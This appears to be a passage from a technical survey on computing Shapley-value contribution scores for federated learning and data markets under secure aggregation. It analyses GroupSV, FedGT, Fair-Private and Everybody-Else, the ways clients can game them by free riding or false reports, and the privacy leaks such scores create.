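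Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, replace the neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new patient by a vote among the K most similar records. The Shapley value of each record then has an exact formula that doesn't involve going through the coalitions. Sort the N records from the most similar to the test patient to the least similar, and let mᵢ be 1 if record i has the patient's correct label and 0 otherwise. Then

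s_N = m_N / N

sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + [ (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / K ] × [ min(K, i) / i ]

Suppose K is 1, the patient is ill, and the three records, from most to least similar, belong to an ill, a healthy and an ill person. The last record gets 1/3, the middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the first gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values add up to 1 because the most similar record gives the right answer.

The hard part is sorting records that nobody is allowed to see. In Peng and colleagues' protocol, the sellers and the buyer secret-share their data among themselves and sort the records jointly. The protocol was up to 21.5 times faster than a straightforward version because it used a sorting method better suited to secret-shared data and left out an unnecessary square root when computing distances.

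Peng and colleagues also calculated values for whole sellers instead of single records. With three sellers, one buyer and 65,536 records, this took 43 minutes for logistic regression, 3.4 hours for the nearest-neighbour classifier, 7.6 hours for a neural network and 35 hours for a decision tree. These times include training on the hidden data, which SecSV avoids by reusing the clients' models. But the test had only three sellers and ran on a single machine that simulated a fast local network. Peng and colleagues leave a private and exact Shapley value for any kind of model to future work.

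Unlike SecSV, their protocol deals with cheating. Each secret-shared number comes with a check value that no party can forge alone, so the others notice if somebody changes a result. The version they tested requires an honest majority, so it can withstand one cheat among the four parties, but not two sellers who collude.

Sellers also publish a fingerprint of their data in advance, so they can't swap in better data for the valuation. Checking 458 randomly chosen blocks takes less than a minute and has a 99% chance of catching a seller who has altered 1% of all blocks. The check doesn't measure the quality of the original data.

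*ZK-Value* (2026) is about checking the same nearest-neighbour values with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince others that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Whoever produces the proof still needs the inputs, so the proof protects participants from a false result but doesn't hide the data from the organiser who calculates the values.

Another way to save time is to test the coalition models without encryption and try to prevent the buyer from subtracting one from another. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026) describes a protocol that appears to shuffle the neurons of each merged model differently, which preserves the model's predictions but makes weight-by-weight subtraction meaningless. The method has a bound on the error of its Shapley value estimates. The protection may be weak, though, because two coalitions that differ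 by one seller have similar models, and a buyer might be able to undo the shuffling by pairing up the neurons with the most similar weights.

Other protocols do not use the Shapley value. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a seller's data would change the buyer's model without training it, by assuming that the model's output changes linearly with its weights. The data's value depends on how closely that change aligns with the change the buyer's own data would cause, much like the comparison with a reference update in the trajectory Shapley value. In tests without encryption, the scores had correlations of 0.82 to 0.97 with a benchmark for how useful one dataset is for another task.

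With the data and the model hidden, the calculation took about two hours for one batch on a large transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. If a batch contains 32 examples, as in the other tests, 5,000 examples would take about 13 days. The protocol detects cheating by the buyer or the seller, but it needs a third party that supplies the random numbers and doesn't collude with either of them.

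*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2025) scores a seller's data in less than 15 minutes for models with millions of weights, not counting the preparation beforehand. The buyer first trains a smaller copy of the model and reveals the copy's middle layers to the seller. The two then score a small, representative part of the seller's data. The score is high if the examples are varied and the model is uncertain about them and often gets them wrong. A seller could raise the score by mislabelling data, because the model's correct predictions would then count as errors. Wong and colleagues assume that the data are authentic, for example because a trusted authority has signed them.

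*SecDVA* and *PrivaDE* value one seller's data for one buyer, which is enough to decide whether to buy but not to divide a reward among several sellers. Suppose hospitals A and B have identical X-rays worth 10, and hospital C has different ones that add another 10. The Shapley value pays A and B 5 each and C 10. Scored separately, each hospital's data is worth 10, so dividing the 20 in proportion to the scores would pay each hospital 6.67. C would get a third less than its Shapley value because A and B have the same data.

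## Scoring groups of clients when individual updates are hidden

With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates, so it lacks nearly all the coalition models needed to compute a Shapley value. SecSV keeps each client's model separate and encrypted, which takes a lot of computing. A compromise that takes less computing is to reveal sums for small groups of clients. The server can then build a model for any combination of groups and compute a Shapley value for each group.

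Ma, Cao and Xiong (2021) propose a method of this kind, GroupSV, in *Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain*. GroupSV is meant for competing organisations, such as banks, that may not trust anyone to run the server. The clients therefore run the server jointly on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, which add an entry only if most of them accept it.

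### A Shapley value for each group

Before training, the clients agree on a utility function, a number of groups and a random seed, and record them on the blockchain. Each client also publishes a public key. Any two clients can combine their own private key with the other's public key to get the same secret, which nobody else can work out. From this secret, they generate the random numbers that cancel in the sum. Each round then has five steps:

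1. Every client uses the seed and the round number to work out the same random division into groups.
2. Each client trains the shared model on its own data, masks the result with the random numbers it shares with the rest of its group, and posts it. The masks cancel within the group, so everyone can see the group's average model.
3. One client, the current leader, averages the group models for every combination of groups, tests the results and calculates each group's Shapley value.
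4. The leader divides each group's value equally among its members.
5. The other clients repeat the calculation and accept the leader's figures only if their own match. Otherwise they wait for another leader.

A client's final score is the sum of its scores from all rounds. With nine clients in three groups, each round requires testing 7 non-empty combinations of groups instead of 511 coalitions of clients. Even if all nine clients run every test, that is only 63 tests per round.

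Suppose nine hospitals start a round with a model that is right 50% of the time. Hospitals 1–3 form group A, 4–6 form group B and 7–9 form group C. The combined models have these accuracies:

| A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 62% | 59% | 76% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

The Shapley values are 15 points for A, 9 for B and 6 for C, which add up to the improvement of 30. Each member of A gets 5 points, each member of B gets 3 and each member of C gets 2. If hospital 3 sent an update of zero, it still gets 5 points, more than any of the honest hospitals in B and C. Hospitals 1 and 2 would then have made group A's whole contribution, and would have received 7.5 points each without hospital 3.

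The blockchain can't prevent this, because repeating the calculation shows only that the leader did the sums correctly. Ma and colleagues assume that clients send honest updates, and leave dishonest ones to future work. The clients also need the test set to repeat the calculation, so any of them could train on it.

### How many groups to use

Ma and colleagues tested GroupSV on 5,620 small images of handwritten digits. They split 80% of the images at random among nine clients and added more noise to each successive client's images. They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are exactly proportional, to compare the GroupSV scores with Shapley values from retraining.

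When the clients' data differed in quality, the scores got closer to the retrained values as the number of groups rose. When all the data were equally good, fewer groups gave more accurate scores, because equal pay within a group was nearly correct. However, the similarity measure can be high even when the scores are inaccurate. If the true values were in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, paying everybody the same would still give a similarity of 0.89.

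The next table gives the running times, along with the size of the smallest group if the clients are divided as evenly as possible.

| Groups | Non-empty combinations | Time | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 s | 4 clients |
| 3 | 7 | 3 s | 3 clients |
| 4 | 15 | 4 s | 2 clients |
| 6 | 63 | 11 s | 1 client |
| 9 | 511 | 77 s | 1 client |
| Retraining every coalition | 511 | 316 s | – |

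More groups give more accurate scores but less privacy. A client alone in its group has no protection. A group of two protects its members from outsiders, but each member can subtract its own model from the group's total to get the other's. In a group of three, each member learns only the sum of the other two models. With nine clients, only the divisions into two or three groups hide every update from the other clients, and these divisions distinguish least between good and bad data.

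### Drawing new groups every round

Because GroupSV draws new groups in each round, a free rider doesn't always share a score with the same clients. Suppose that eight honest clients each add one point per round, a free rider adds nothing, and contributions add up. If the groups of three never changed, the free rider and the two clients in its group would each get 0.67 points per round, while the other six would get 1.

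With new groups, each honest client shares with the free rider in a quarter of the rounds and averages 0.92. The honest clients therefore end up equal over many rounds, but the free rider still gets 0.67 per round, or 73% of an honest client's pay. In general, with n clients in groups of k, the average gap between two clients' payments is

(n − k) / (k(n − 1))

times the gap between their contributions. This is a quarter for nine clients in groups of three, and an eleventh for 100 clients in groups of ten.

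The organiser could correct for this by multiplying each client's distance from the average payment by four. The average is 0.89, so the free rider's score falls to 0 and an honest client's rises to 1. However, this also multiplies the random error, and after ten rounds an honest client's corrected score would typically be off by about 0.18. When contributions overlap, as they usually do in training, the correction is only approximate.

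Changing the groups between rounds also weakens privacy. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) points out that secure aggregation protects only a single round. If the server learns the sum of the models from users 1, 2 and 3 in one round and from users 1 and 2 in the next, and the models have hardly changed, the difference between the sums is roughly user 3's model.

The same arithmetic works on the nine clients. They can form groups of three over four rounds so that every pair shares a group exactly once. The four group sums that include hospital 1 then add up to four times hospital 1's model plus one copy of every other hospital's. Subtracting the sum of all nine models, which is public, leaves three times hospital 1's model. Random groups would usually need more rounds to reveal a model, but fixed groups would never reveal more than the three group sums if the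 models stayed the same.

So and colleagues prove a similar result for a server that picks random sets of users. If the users' models stay the same from round to round and the server picks a constant fraction of users each time, it can almost certainly recover every individual model after as many rounds as there are users. Real models change, which makes the recovery less exact, but they change less as training converges.

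Their remedy is to keep small batches of users together, so that the server can never isolate fewer than a chosen number of models. This leaves fewer sets of users to choose from, so fewer take part in each round on average and training is slower. In GroupSV, clients who always stayed together would get the same pay. Two clients' scores can differ only if some group includes one without the other, and such groups help the server separate their updates.

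### Overlapping groups

In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) choose the groups in advance instead of at random. They borrow from group testing, which finds a few infected people among many by testing pooled samples. In their small example, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another. If the first group's model looks bad and the second's looks good, clients 2, 3 and 5 are cleared, leaving 1 and 4 as suspects.

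The experiments mostly use 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four. The server tests each group's model on 100 labelled examples and clusters the groups by accuracy and by a one-number summary of the model's weights. It treats the most accurate cluster as clean. Since these tests can be wrong, the server calculates how likely each client is to be malicious given all eight results. It removes the clients it suspects and continues training with ordinary secure aggregation.

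The groups come from an error-correcting code, chosen so that no combination of the eight sums involves fewer than four clients. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues conclude that this is as private as secure aggregation among four clients. But So and colleagues consider this kind of guarantee weak, because a combination may give one model a large weight and the others tiny ones, which nearly reveals that model.

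Removing a client can also expose its model, which matters most when the client was honest. If the server drops one client and the other models hardly change, subtracting the new sum from the old one gives roughly that client's model, as in So and colleagues' example with three users.

In one test, five of the 15 clients labelled their pictures of horses as deer. With no defence, the final model mistook 38% of horses for deer. One version of FedGT cut this to 5.3%, compared with 3.7% if the server had known the attackers from the start. But overall accuracy fell from 78.1% to 76.5%, because the server removed honest clients too. The loss was larger on images of skin lesions, where the clients had different kinds of data. With five attackers, average accuracy across the classes fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. A second version, which removes only as many clients as it estimates are malicious, got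 61.4%, but it missed more attackers in the horse test.

FedGT classifies each client as malicious or benign but does not calculate its share of the reward. An organiser could use it to refuse payment to suspected free riders before dividing the money, but a hospital with unusual patients might then be misclassified and get nothing.

### Inferring quality from the sum

Even a single sum per round reveals something about individual clients if different clients take part each time. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, score clients using only a test set and a list of who took part in which round. They use three rules:

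- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone in it gets +1.
- Everyone in that previous round gets −1.
- If a round makes the model worse, everyone in it gets −1.

The first two rules rely on improvements normally shrinking as training goes on. Suppose hospitals 1 and 4 raise accuracy by one point in round 7, and hospitals 2 and 5 raise it by three in round 8. Then 2 and 5 get +1, and 1 and 4 get −1. A single score is weak evidence about a hospital, since a good hospital may have had a bad partner, but partners change and each hospital's scores are summed across rounds.

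Pejó, Tótth and Biczók randomised a different share of each client's image labels and trained for 100 rounds, with 2 of 5, 5 of 25 or 10 of 100 clients in each round. The scores ranked the clients by data quality better than chance in all 12 settings, but less well with more clients. A leave-one-out score, which uses the individual updates, was more accurate, as one would expect.

Attackers were also easier to detect from the scores than free riders. When one of five clients sent reversed updates, its score ended 23 to 27 points below those of the honest clients on average. With 100 clients, the gap was 1.4 to 5 points. Among 25 clients, a free rider that sent an update of zero scored 0 to 6.6 points lower than the rest, depending on the images and the network.

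These scores would be awkward to use for payments because two of the three rules subtract points, so even the best clients tend to have negative totals. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó (2025) add in *Detect & Score* that the method is too unreliable at finding misbehaving clients, because it depends on which clients the server selects. They combine it with FedGT, which is better at finding attackers but doesn't measure contributions.

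The results also point to a privacy risk. Secure aggregation hides a hospital's update, but the server, or a rival hospital that receives the model each round, may still learn that the hospital's data are poor. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók regard this as a flaw in federated learning and suggest hiding who took part, adding noise, or having every client take part in every round. The last option removes the leak because the sum then always covers the same clients. But it also means that ten hospitals that always train together could not score each other this way. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues note that neither this scoring method nor FedGT has the Shapley value's fairness properties built in.

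### Who computes, who checks and who pays

GroupSV only produces scores, while *FedCoin* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) also distributes payments. A buyer who wants a model deposits a budget with the server. In the paper's example, 70% goes to the clients, 10% to the server and 20% to the miners, the computers that maintain the blockchain. The miners compete to calculate Shapley values. This replaces the puzzles that Bitcoin's miners solve, which have no other use.

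Each miner evaluates random orders of arrival and keeps broadcasting its estimate of the clients' Shapley values, along with the number of orders it used. The miners average all the estimates, giving more weight to those based on more orders. The first miner whose own estimate is close enough to the average wins the round. The others check that the winner's estimate is close to the average it reported, and that this average is close to their own. The server then sends the winner both the miners' fee and the clients' money, and the winner pays the clients in proportion to their Shapley values, except that clients with negative values get nothing.

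Liu, Sun and colleagues argue that the system is safe as long as no more than half of the miners collude. But the published checks don't verify how many orders a miner has evaluated, so one miner could claim an enormous number and pull everybody's average towards its own figures. A miner could also pass the closeness test without doing any work by copying the average of the others' estimates.

FedCoin doesn't solve the privacy problem either. The server is supposed to combine the updates by secure aggregation, but the task it gives to the miners includes every client's individual update, which secure aggregation would hide from the server.

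In the experiment, 100 clients held handwritten digits, some with all ten digits and others with as few as one. Clients with five or fewer different digits had negative values on average. At the strictest settings, the winning miner evaluated about 2,500 random orders of the clients, or 250,000 model tests, while the other miners did similar work.

*SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewards clients with the model itself. Its example is forecasting sudden surges of passengers on China's high-speed railways, where stations and weather services have different data. A committee of validators scores each client on how much it helps to predict rare surges and how varied and clean its data are. To save time, the validators merge clients with a similar effect on predicting rare surges, calculate Shapley values for the merged groups, and divide each group's value among its members according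 to their individual effects. GroupSV can't divide a group's value this way because it has no access to those effects.

The validators then vote on which clients to admit. Admitted clients receive the new model, and those with higher scores have more influence on it. The others do not receive it, which strongly penalizes free riders but also any honest station that is wrongly given a low score. The system assumes that dishonest validators hold less than a third of the votes.

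| | Who computes | Who checks | Who pays | What the scorers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupSV | A leader among the clients | The other clients, by repeating the work | Nobody | Group averages |
| FedCoin | Competing miners | The other miners | The buyer, through the server and the winning miner | Every update |
| SI-ChainFL | Validators | The validators' vote | Nobody, since the reward is the model | Every update, with noise added |

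The rail data are real and cover passengers at 108 stations over 731 days, but the clients and validators were simulated on one machine, as were FedCoin's miners. When 90% of clients sent poisoned updates, SI-ChainFL was 89.4% accurate on the rail data, compared with 75.3% for a method that combines updates using a kind of median.

These results are hard to reconcile with the privacy settings that Zhao and colleagues report. Each client shrinks its update to a length of at most 1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 8 to every weight. For a model with a million weights, the noise would be about 8,000 times as long as the update. Averaging over 70 clients would cut that ratio to about 950. A model trained that way should learn almost nothing, so the experiments probably used much less noise, which would give the stations much less privacy.

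GroupSV's blockchain was also a simulation. Ma and colleagues plan to study how it would run on existing platforms such as Ethereum, where they expect that limited transaction capacity may be a bottleneck. Their digit model has only about 650 weights, but an X-ray model may have millions, and every hospital would have to post a masked copy of it to the blockchain in every round.

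## Scores that clients compute about themselves and each other

Splitting clients into groups gives the server more models to test but hides each client's update less well. If nine hospitals instead add all their updates into one sum, the server has only the model from before the round, M₀, and the one after it, M. Each hospital also knows its own update, Uᵢ, so it can build two more models by subtracting Uᵢ from M, which leaves out its own update, or adding Uᵢ to M₀, which leaves out everyone else's. In 2021, Pejó, Biczók and Ács suggested estimating Shapley values from these four models. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues have since turned the idea into two scores, Fair-Private and Everybody-Else, which both assume that every client holds the same test set.

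### Averaging the first and last places

Fair-Private averages the leave-one-out score, which treats a client as the last to arrive, with what the client adds when it arrives first:

α(i) = ½ × { [v(M) − v(M − Uᵢ)] + [v(M₀ + Uᵢ) − v(M₀)] }

FP(i) = v(M) × α(i) / [α(1) + … + α(N)]

Each client tests its two private models and sends the results to the server, which does the remaining work. With nine clients, this takes 20 tests per round instead of the 512 needed to test every subset of clients.

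α uses only the first and last of the positions that the Shapley value averages over. This makes no difference if a client's contribution changes by the same amount from each position to the next, because the average of the first and last then equals the average of all of them. On the three-user noise map, Fair-Private gives 0.674, 1.538 and 2.403, close to the Shapley values of 0.667, 1.538 and 2.410. Leave-one-out scores scaled up to the same total are further away, at 0.538, 1.538 and 2.538.

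The method fails when clients add value only by joining in the middle. Suppose a model learns to recognise a disease only once five of the nine hospitals have joined. No hospital adds anything by joining first or last, so every α is zero and the formula divides by zero. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest using only one of α's two parts when the total is zero, but here both parts are zero.

Negative totals cause a different problem. If two hospitals' updates made the model worse by 1 and 3 points, their α values are −1 and −3. Dividing these by the total of −4 gives shares of 25% and 75%, so the hospital that did more damage gets more money. Sharing out the round's improvement, v(M) − v(M₀), instead of v(M) would usually fix this, since the improvement would be negative too.

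### Which axioms can survive

Fair-Private is efficient and symmetric and pays a null player nothing, but it is not additive because of the rescaling. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues say that no score can be linear (a slightly stronger form of additive), efficient and compatible with secure aggregation at once. They give up linearity because a group of hospitals usually has a fixed budget to divide, and because they regard linearity as a technical condition rather than a fairness one.

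The claim needs another condition, because two of the alternatives to the Shapley value compared in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (Feys, 2026) are counterexamples. Equal division gives everyone v(N)/N. Equal-surplus division gives each client its worth alone plus an equal part of whatever remains. Both are linear and efficient, and neither needs a model that secure aggregation hides, but they lack the null-player property. If the group also requires that property and symmetry, Shapley's theorem leaves only the Shapley value, which depends on the worth of every coalition.

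Even then, the impossibility starts only with four clients. Three clients have eight coalitions: the empty one, the three single clients, the three pairs and the full group. Each pair is the full group without one client, so the clients can together supply the accuracy of every coalition's model, and the server can compute the exact Shapley value.

### Scoring a client from the others' reports

A hospital that computes its own Fair-Private score can simply report a better one. Everybody-Else is meant to prevent this. Client j cannot tell how much any particular rival contributed, but it can tell how much all the others contributed together. Its report is

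r(j) = ½ × { [v(M) − v(M₀ + Uⱼ)] + [v(M − Uⱼ) − v(M₀)] }

The first bracket is what the others add to client j's update, and the second is what they achieve without it. The score of client i uses everybody's report except its own:

E(i) = [ sum of r(j) over all j except i ] / (N − 1)²

EE(i) = v(M) × E(i) / [E(1) + … + E(N)]

Dividing by (N − 1)² averages N − 1 reports and then splits the result among the N − 1 clients that each report covers. Client i's contribution is in every report used for its score, while each other client's contribution is missing from the one report that client wrote, so the score is supposed to reflect client i more than the others.

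In the paper's example, clients A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 2 alone, and their contributions simply add up.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth alone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Report on the other two | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fair-Private | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Everybody-Else | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

A's score is (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75, although A contributed nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues use the example to show that Everybody-Else lacks the null-player property. They call this a small sacrifice, because a free rider in federated learning would send noise or random weights rather than an update of zero, which is easy to detect.

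### Almost equal pay

The null player is not the only one affected. C contributed twice as much as B and gets only 25% more. With more clients the differences almost disappear. If contributions add up to a total of V, and client j's part is vⱼ, then client j's report is V − vⱼ. Summing the reports of everybody except i gives (N − 1)V − (V − vᵢ), so

EE(i) = [ (N − 2)V + vᵢ ] / (N − 1)²

The client's own contribution has a weight of 1, while the total has a weight of N − 2. The table gives the share of the money paid to a client who contributes nothing and to one who contributes everything.

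| Clients | Contributes nothing | Contributes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| 15 | 6.6% | 7.1% |

If nine hospitals divide $300,000, one that supplied a ninth of the value gets $33,333 and one that supplied nothing gets $32,813. The $520 difference would pay for labelling very few X-rays.

Game theorists have also studied mixtures of this kind. Feys describes the egalitarian Shapley values, which combine the Shapley value with an equal split because someone who is unable to contribute may still deserve a share. A group would normally choose the proportions, but under Everybody-Else the number of clients determines them. When contributions are additive, the equal split makes up three quarters of the score with three clients and 63/64 with nine.

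Teachers face a milder version of the problem when students grade each other's share of a team project. Duzhin (2019), in *Learning in teams*, considers three students who did a half, a quarter and a quarter of the work. If each student honestly splits one point between the other two, the student who did half gets 44% of the points instead of 50%. Everybody-Else would give that student 37.5%. Duzhin corrects this by asking each student how the others compare with one another. Secure aggregation rules that out because a hospital sees only the sum of the other hospitals' updates.

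Nearly equal pay also rewards clients for registering fake participants. A hospital with a ninth of the value could register a second hospital with no data and raise its combined share of the pay from 11.1% to 19.9%. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that no one registers fake participants.

*Inferring contributions in privacy preserving federated learning*, by Pejó and Jaramillo Velez, describes an earlier version of Everybody-Else in which each client tests the models on its own data instead of a common test set. This version uses only the first bracket of the report, the gain from adding everybody else. With three clients whose tumour records had different amounts of noise, its scores were closer to the Shapley values than self-evaluation scores were. The hospitals would not need to agree on or share a test set, but each would measure with its own patients, and a model that is good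 for one hospital can be bad for another. Nobody else could check which patients a hospital used.

### Good rankings

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the new scores on the same nine clients and four image datasets that they used to compare the round-based value with retraining. They computed the scores from the tenth round of training alone. The table gives the scores' rank correlation with the round-based Shapley values, averaged over ten runs.

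| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.821 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.002 |
| Brain scans | 0.793 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.083 |
| Tissue samples | 0.546 | 0.944 | 0.946 | 0.211 |
| Photographs | 0.684 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.004 |

The two new scores' correlations with retrained Shapley values were a little lower for most datasets, at 0.83 to 0.98, but still well above those of leave-one-out. This is roughly what one would expect, given how closely the round-based and retrained values agreed for these clients.

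Cosine similarity did so badly that the test may have been unfair. Other researchers compare the directions of the updates, but the formula printed in this paper compares the whole models, M₀ + Uᵢ and M. Both consist mostly of M₀, so every client's similarity is close to 1 and the ranking depends on tiny differences.

The new scores become less accurate as the group grows, because they always use the same two positions, however many there are. With six clients, Fair-Private's rank correlation with the round-based values was between 0.94 and 0.98. With 15, it was between 0.84 and 0.87, and leave-one-out had fallen to between 0.43 and 0.68. No experiment used more than 15 clients. Scores were less accurate in the fifth round than in the fifteenth, and clients with similar data were harder to rank, as in most of the other studies.

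Two further experiments tested uses for the scores. In one, nine clients had between none and all of their labels randomised, and the server gave more weight to updates from clients with high scores. This produced a better model than plain averaging, leave-one-out or cosine similarity did, and one almost as good as the round-based value produced. In the other, one client deliberately swapped labels. Over ten runs, both new scores ranked it last almost as often as the round-based value did, and more often than leave-one-out did.

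However, the attacker in that test corrupted its data but reported its own results truthfully. Fair-Private and leave-one-out both depend on that report, and an attacker trying to sabotage the model has no reason to report truthfully.

### Why the payments can still be wrong

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues point out that a ranking is not enough, because scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 would divide $10,000 very differently from scores of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, although the order is the same. So they also measure the distance between each set of scores and the Shapley values. But before comparing them, they subtract the lowest score from all the others and divide by the mean.

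That step removes exactly the error that Everybody-Else makes. In the three-client example, subtracting the minimum from 0.75, 1 and 1.25 leaves 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and dividing by their mean gives 0, 1 and 2. The measured distance from the Shapley values is then zero, yet A would still receive a quarter of the money if payments were proportional to the original scores.

The two new scores should in fact do equally well on this measure. Adding the formulas for r(j) and α(j) gives

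r(j) = V − α(j), where V = v(M) − v(M₀)

so a client's report on the others is just the round's improvement minus its own Fair-Private contribution. E(i) is then a constant plus α(i)/(N − 1)². As long as the totals are positive, both scores rank honest clients identically and are identical after the adjustment. The published rank correlations do nearly match. The distances from the retrained values don't, at 0.775 for Everybody-Else and 0.205 for Fair-Private on the brain scans. The experiments must have computed at least one of the scores differently from the printed formulas, or used different runs for each.

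### The same lie works under both scores

The paper assumes that clients train honestly because they all want a good model, but may lie afterwards to raise their scores. The first assumption is generous, since Pejo and colleagues showed that a client who knows the test set can shape its update to score better.

Under Fair-Private, lying about the results is easy. Client A, who contributed nothing, can claim that its update alone produces the whole improvement and that the model gains nothing without it. A then reports α = 3, the sum of the α values rises from 3 to 6, and A gets half the money, 1.5 instead of 0.

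Everybody-Else is supposed to be immune. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues argue that the two values a client could falsify do not appear in the sum for its own score. This is true of E(i), but the rescaling then divides by a total that includes every client's report. If R is the sum of all the reports, the share of the money that goes to client i works out at

[ 1 − r(i)/R ] / (N − 1)

A client raises its share by lowering its report on the others. If A tells the same lie as before, its report falls from 3 to 0 and the scores change from 0.75, 1 and 1.25 to 1.5, 0.5 and 1, which doubles A's pay. If the server accepts negative reports, which can be genuine when the others' updates do harm, A could report −1 and get 75% of the money.

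The paper warns that a client could understate its report to reduce the others' scores. It treats this as a separate weakness, but with a fixed budget, the client that understates its report gains part of what the others lose. In the paper's test with six clients and brain scans, a single client's report made up between 13% and 31% of another client's score. The table of these influences shows zero for each client's influence on itself because it covers the sums before rescaling.

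Everybody-Else limits how much a liar can gain, mainly because it pays everyone similar amounts. With nine clients whose contributions are additive, the same lie raises the share of a client who contributes nothing from 0% to 50% under Fair-Private, but only from 10.9% to 12.5% under Everybody-Else. That 12.5% is still as much as a client who supplied all the value would get.

Under Everybody-Else, a client's own report still affects its rank, because client i ranks above client k whenever i's report is lower than k's. A server that used the scores to find saboteurs would therefore be relying on the saboteurs' own reports, as it would with Fair-Private.

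### Can any rule ignore a client's own report?

In *Impartial division of a dollar*, de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) studied partners who divide a profit by judging each other's share. They call a rule impartial if nobody's report affects their own payment. Rescaling an impartial rule's payments to fit the budget destroys this property, but for four or more partners they found an impartial rule that pays out exactly the whole dollar. It splits the dollar into equal parts, one per partner. For each part, it ignores that partner's opinion, divides the money among the others in a way that never overspends but may leave some over, and gives that partner the remainder.

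Their method works because a partner can say that Ann deserves twice as much as Bob. Under secure aggregation, a hospital sees only the sum of the other hospitals' updates, so it cannot report that one of them deserves more than another. A rule must then pay every hospital the same if it treats all hospitals alike, always pays out exactly the budget, and ignores a hospital's own report when setting its payment.

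The proof starts with nine hospitals that all send the same report, so each gets a ninth of the total. Suppose hospital 1 changes its report. Its own pay can't change, so the other eight still share eight ninths, and because their positions are identical, each still gets a ninth. Now hospital 2 changes its report as well. For hospitals 1 and 2, only one of the other eight reports is unusual, and the previous step showed that a hospital in that position gets a ninth. The other seven split the rest equally, so they get a ninth too. Repeating the step for each remaining hospital covers every possible set of reports.

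Clients will therefore have some influence over their own payments if the group keeps the budget fixed and wants unequal pay. The group could instead pay the scores E(i) without rescaling, and let the organiser keep or cover the difference. The difference may be small. On the noise map, the unrescaled scores add up to 4.598 instead of 4.615. Nobody could then gain by lying, but a hospital could still lower its rivals' pay, and the payments would be as close to equal as before.

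### Catching false reports

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two defences, replacing the sum of reports by a median or looking for anomalous reports. They tested neither.

A median stops one extreme report from moving the others' scores very far. But with nine clients, each client's score would be the median of the eight reports from the others, so the clients would have at most three different scores. The four clients with the lowest reports would share one score, the middle client would have another, and the four with the highest reports would share a third. This limit applies to both sums in the formula, one for each bracket. A free rider could still move into the best-paid group by sending a low report.

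Anomaly detection has worked better, at least in a different setting. *TRIP-Shapley* (Anada, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) simulated 25 clients that sent their models directly to neighbours. Each client calculated Shapley values for itself and its neighbours and reported them to a coordinator. Some clients cheated by adding 0.5 to their own or their accomplices' values in every round, and by sending a spoiled version of their starting model to make their training seem more effective. When clients had similar data, the cheats' combined score reached up to 4 times its honest level without defences and stayed below 2.22 times that level with them.

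The coordinator finds false values by comparing the values that several neighbours report for the same client. It made no mistakes when cheating clients acted alone. When three, five or seven of them worked together, it caught them all, but it also flagged an average of six or seven honest reports per round. Anada and colleagues did not measure how much this distorted the honest clients' scores.

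This defence doesn't work with secure aggregation, where only hospital 4 can test the model without hospital 4's update, so the server has no other report to compare with hospital 4's. The server could check only whether the reported number is unusual compared with the other hospitals' numbers, and an honest hospital with rare cases may well have an unusual one.

Witt and colleagues give clients a reason to be honest by paying them for agreement, rather than trying to catch dishonest ones. The version with shared examples could run alongside secure aggregation if the hospitals let the server see how their own models classify those examples.

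Cryptography offers a more direct solution. Pejó, Biczók and Ács expected in 2021 that verifiable computation, zero-knowledge proofs and commitments could stop clients from cheating. A hospital would commit to its update by publishing a fingerprint of it. It would then prove, without revealing the update, that it masked this same update for the sum and that the accuracies it reports come from testing the right models on the agreed test set.

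With such proofs, the group could trust Fair-Private, whose payments are much closer to the Shapley value, so it would not need Everybody-Else. Each hospital would have to prove the results of two model tests per round, and nobody has measured how long this takes for an X-ray model. The proofs would not hide those results from the server, which would still learn how accurate the model is with each hospital's update alone.

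## Adding noise to the published scores

Even if cryptography hides the updates perfectly, a payment can still reveal something about the other participants, as user 1's payment did on the noise map. When individual records are scored, a score can reveal whether a particular person is in the dataset.

### Finding out who is in the data

*Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack on the nearest-neighbour values that Peng and colleagues computed on hidden data. The attacker has a copy of somebody's medical record and wants to know whether a database contains the original. If the database covers only patients with one disease, finding the record there reveals a diagnosis. The attacker submits the copy as a new record and looks at its score, which will be lower if the database already contains the original, because the two records share the credit.

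In the earlier example with one test patient and three records, the most similar record scored 5/6. Suppose that record is the attacker's copy. If the database also holds the original, there are four records, and the same formula gives the copy 5/12. An attacker who knew the other records could therefore tell with certainty whether the original is in the database.

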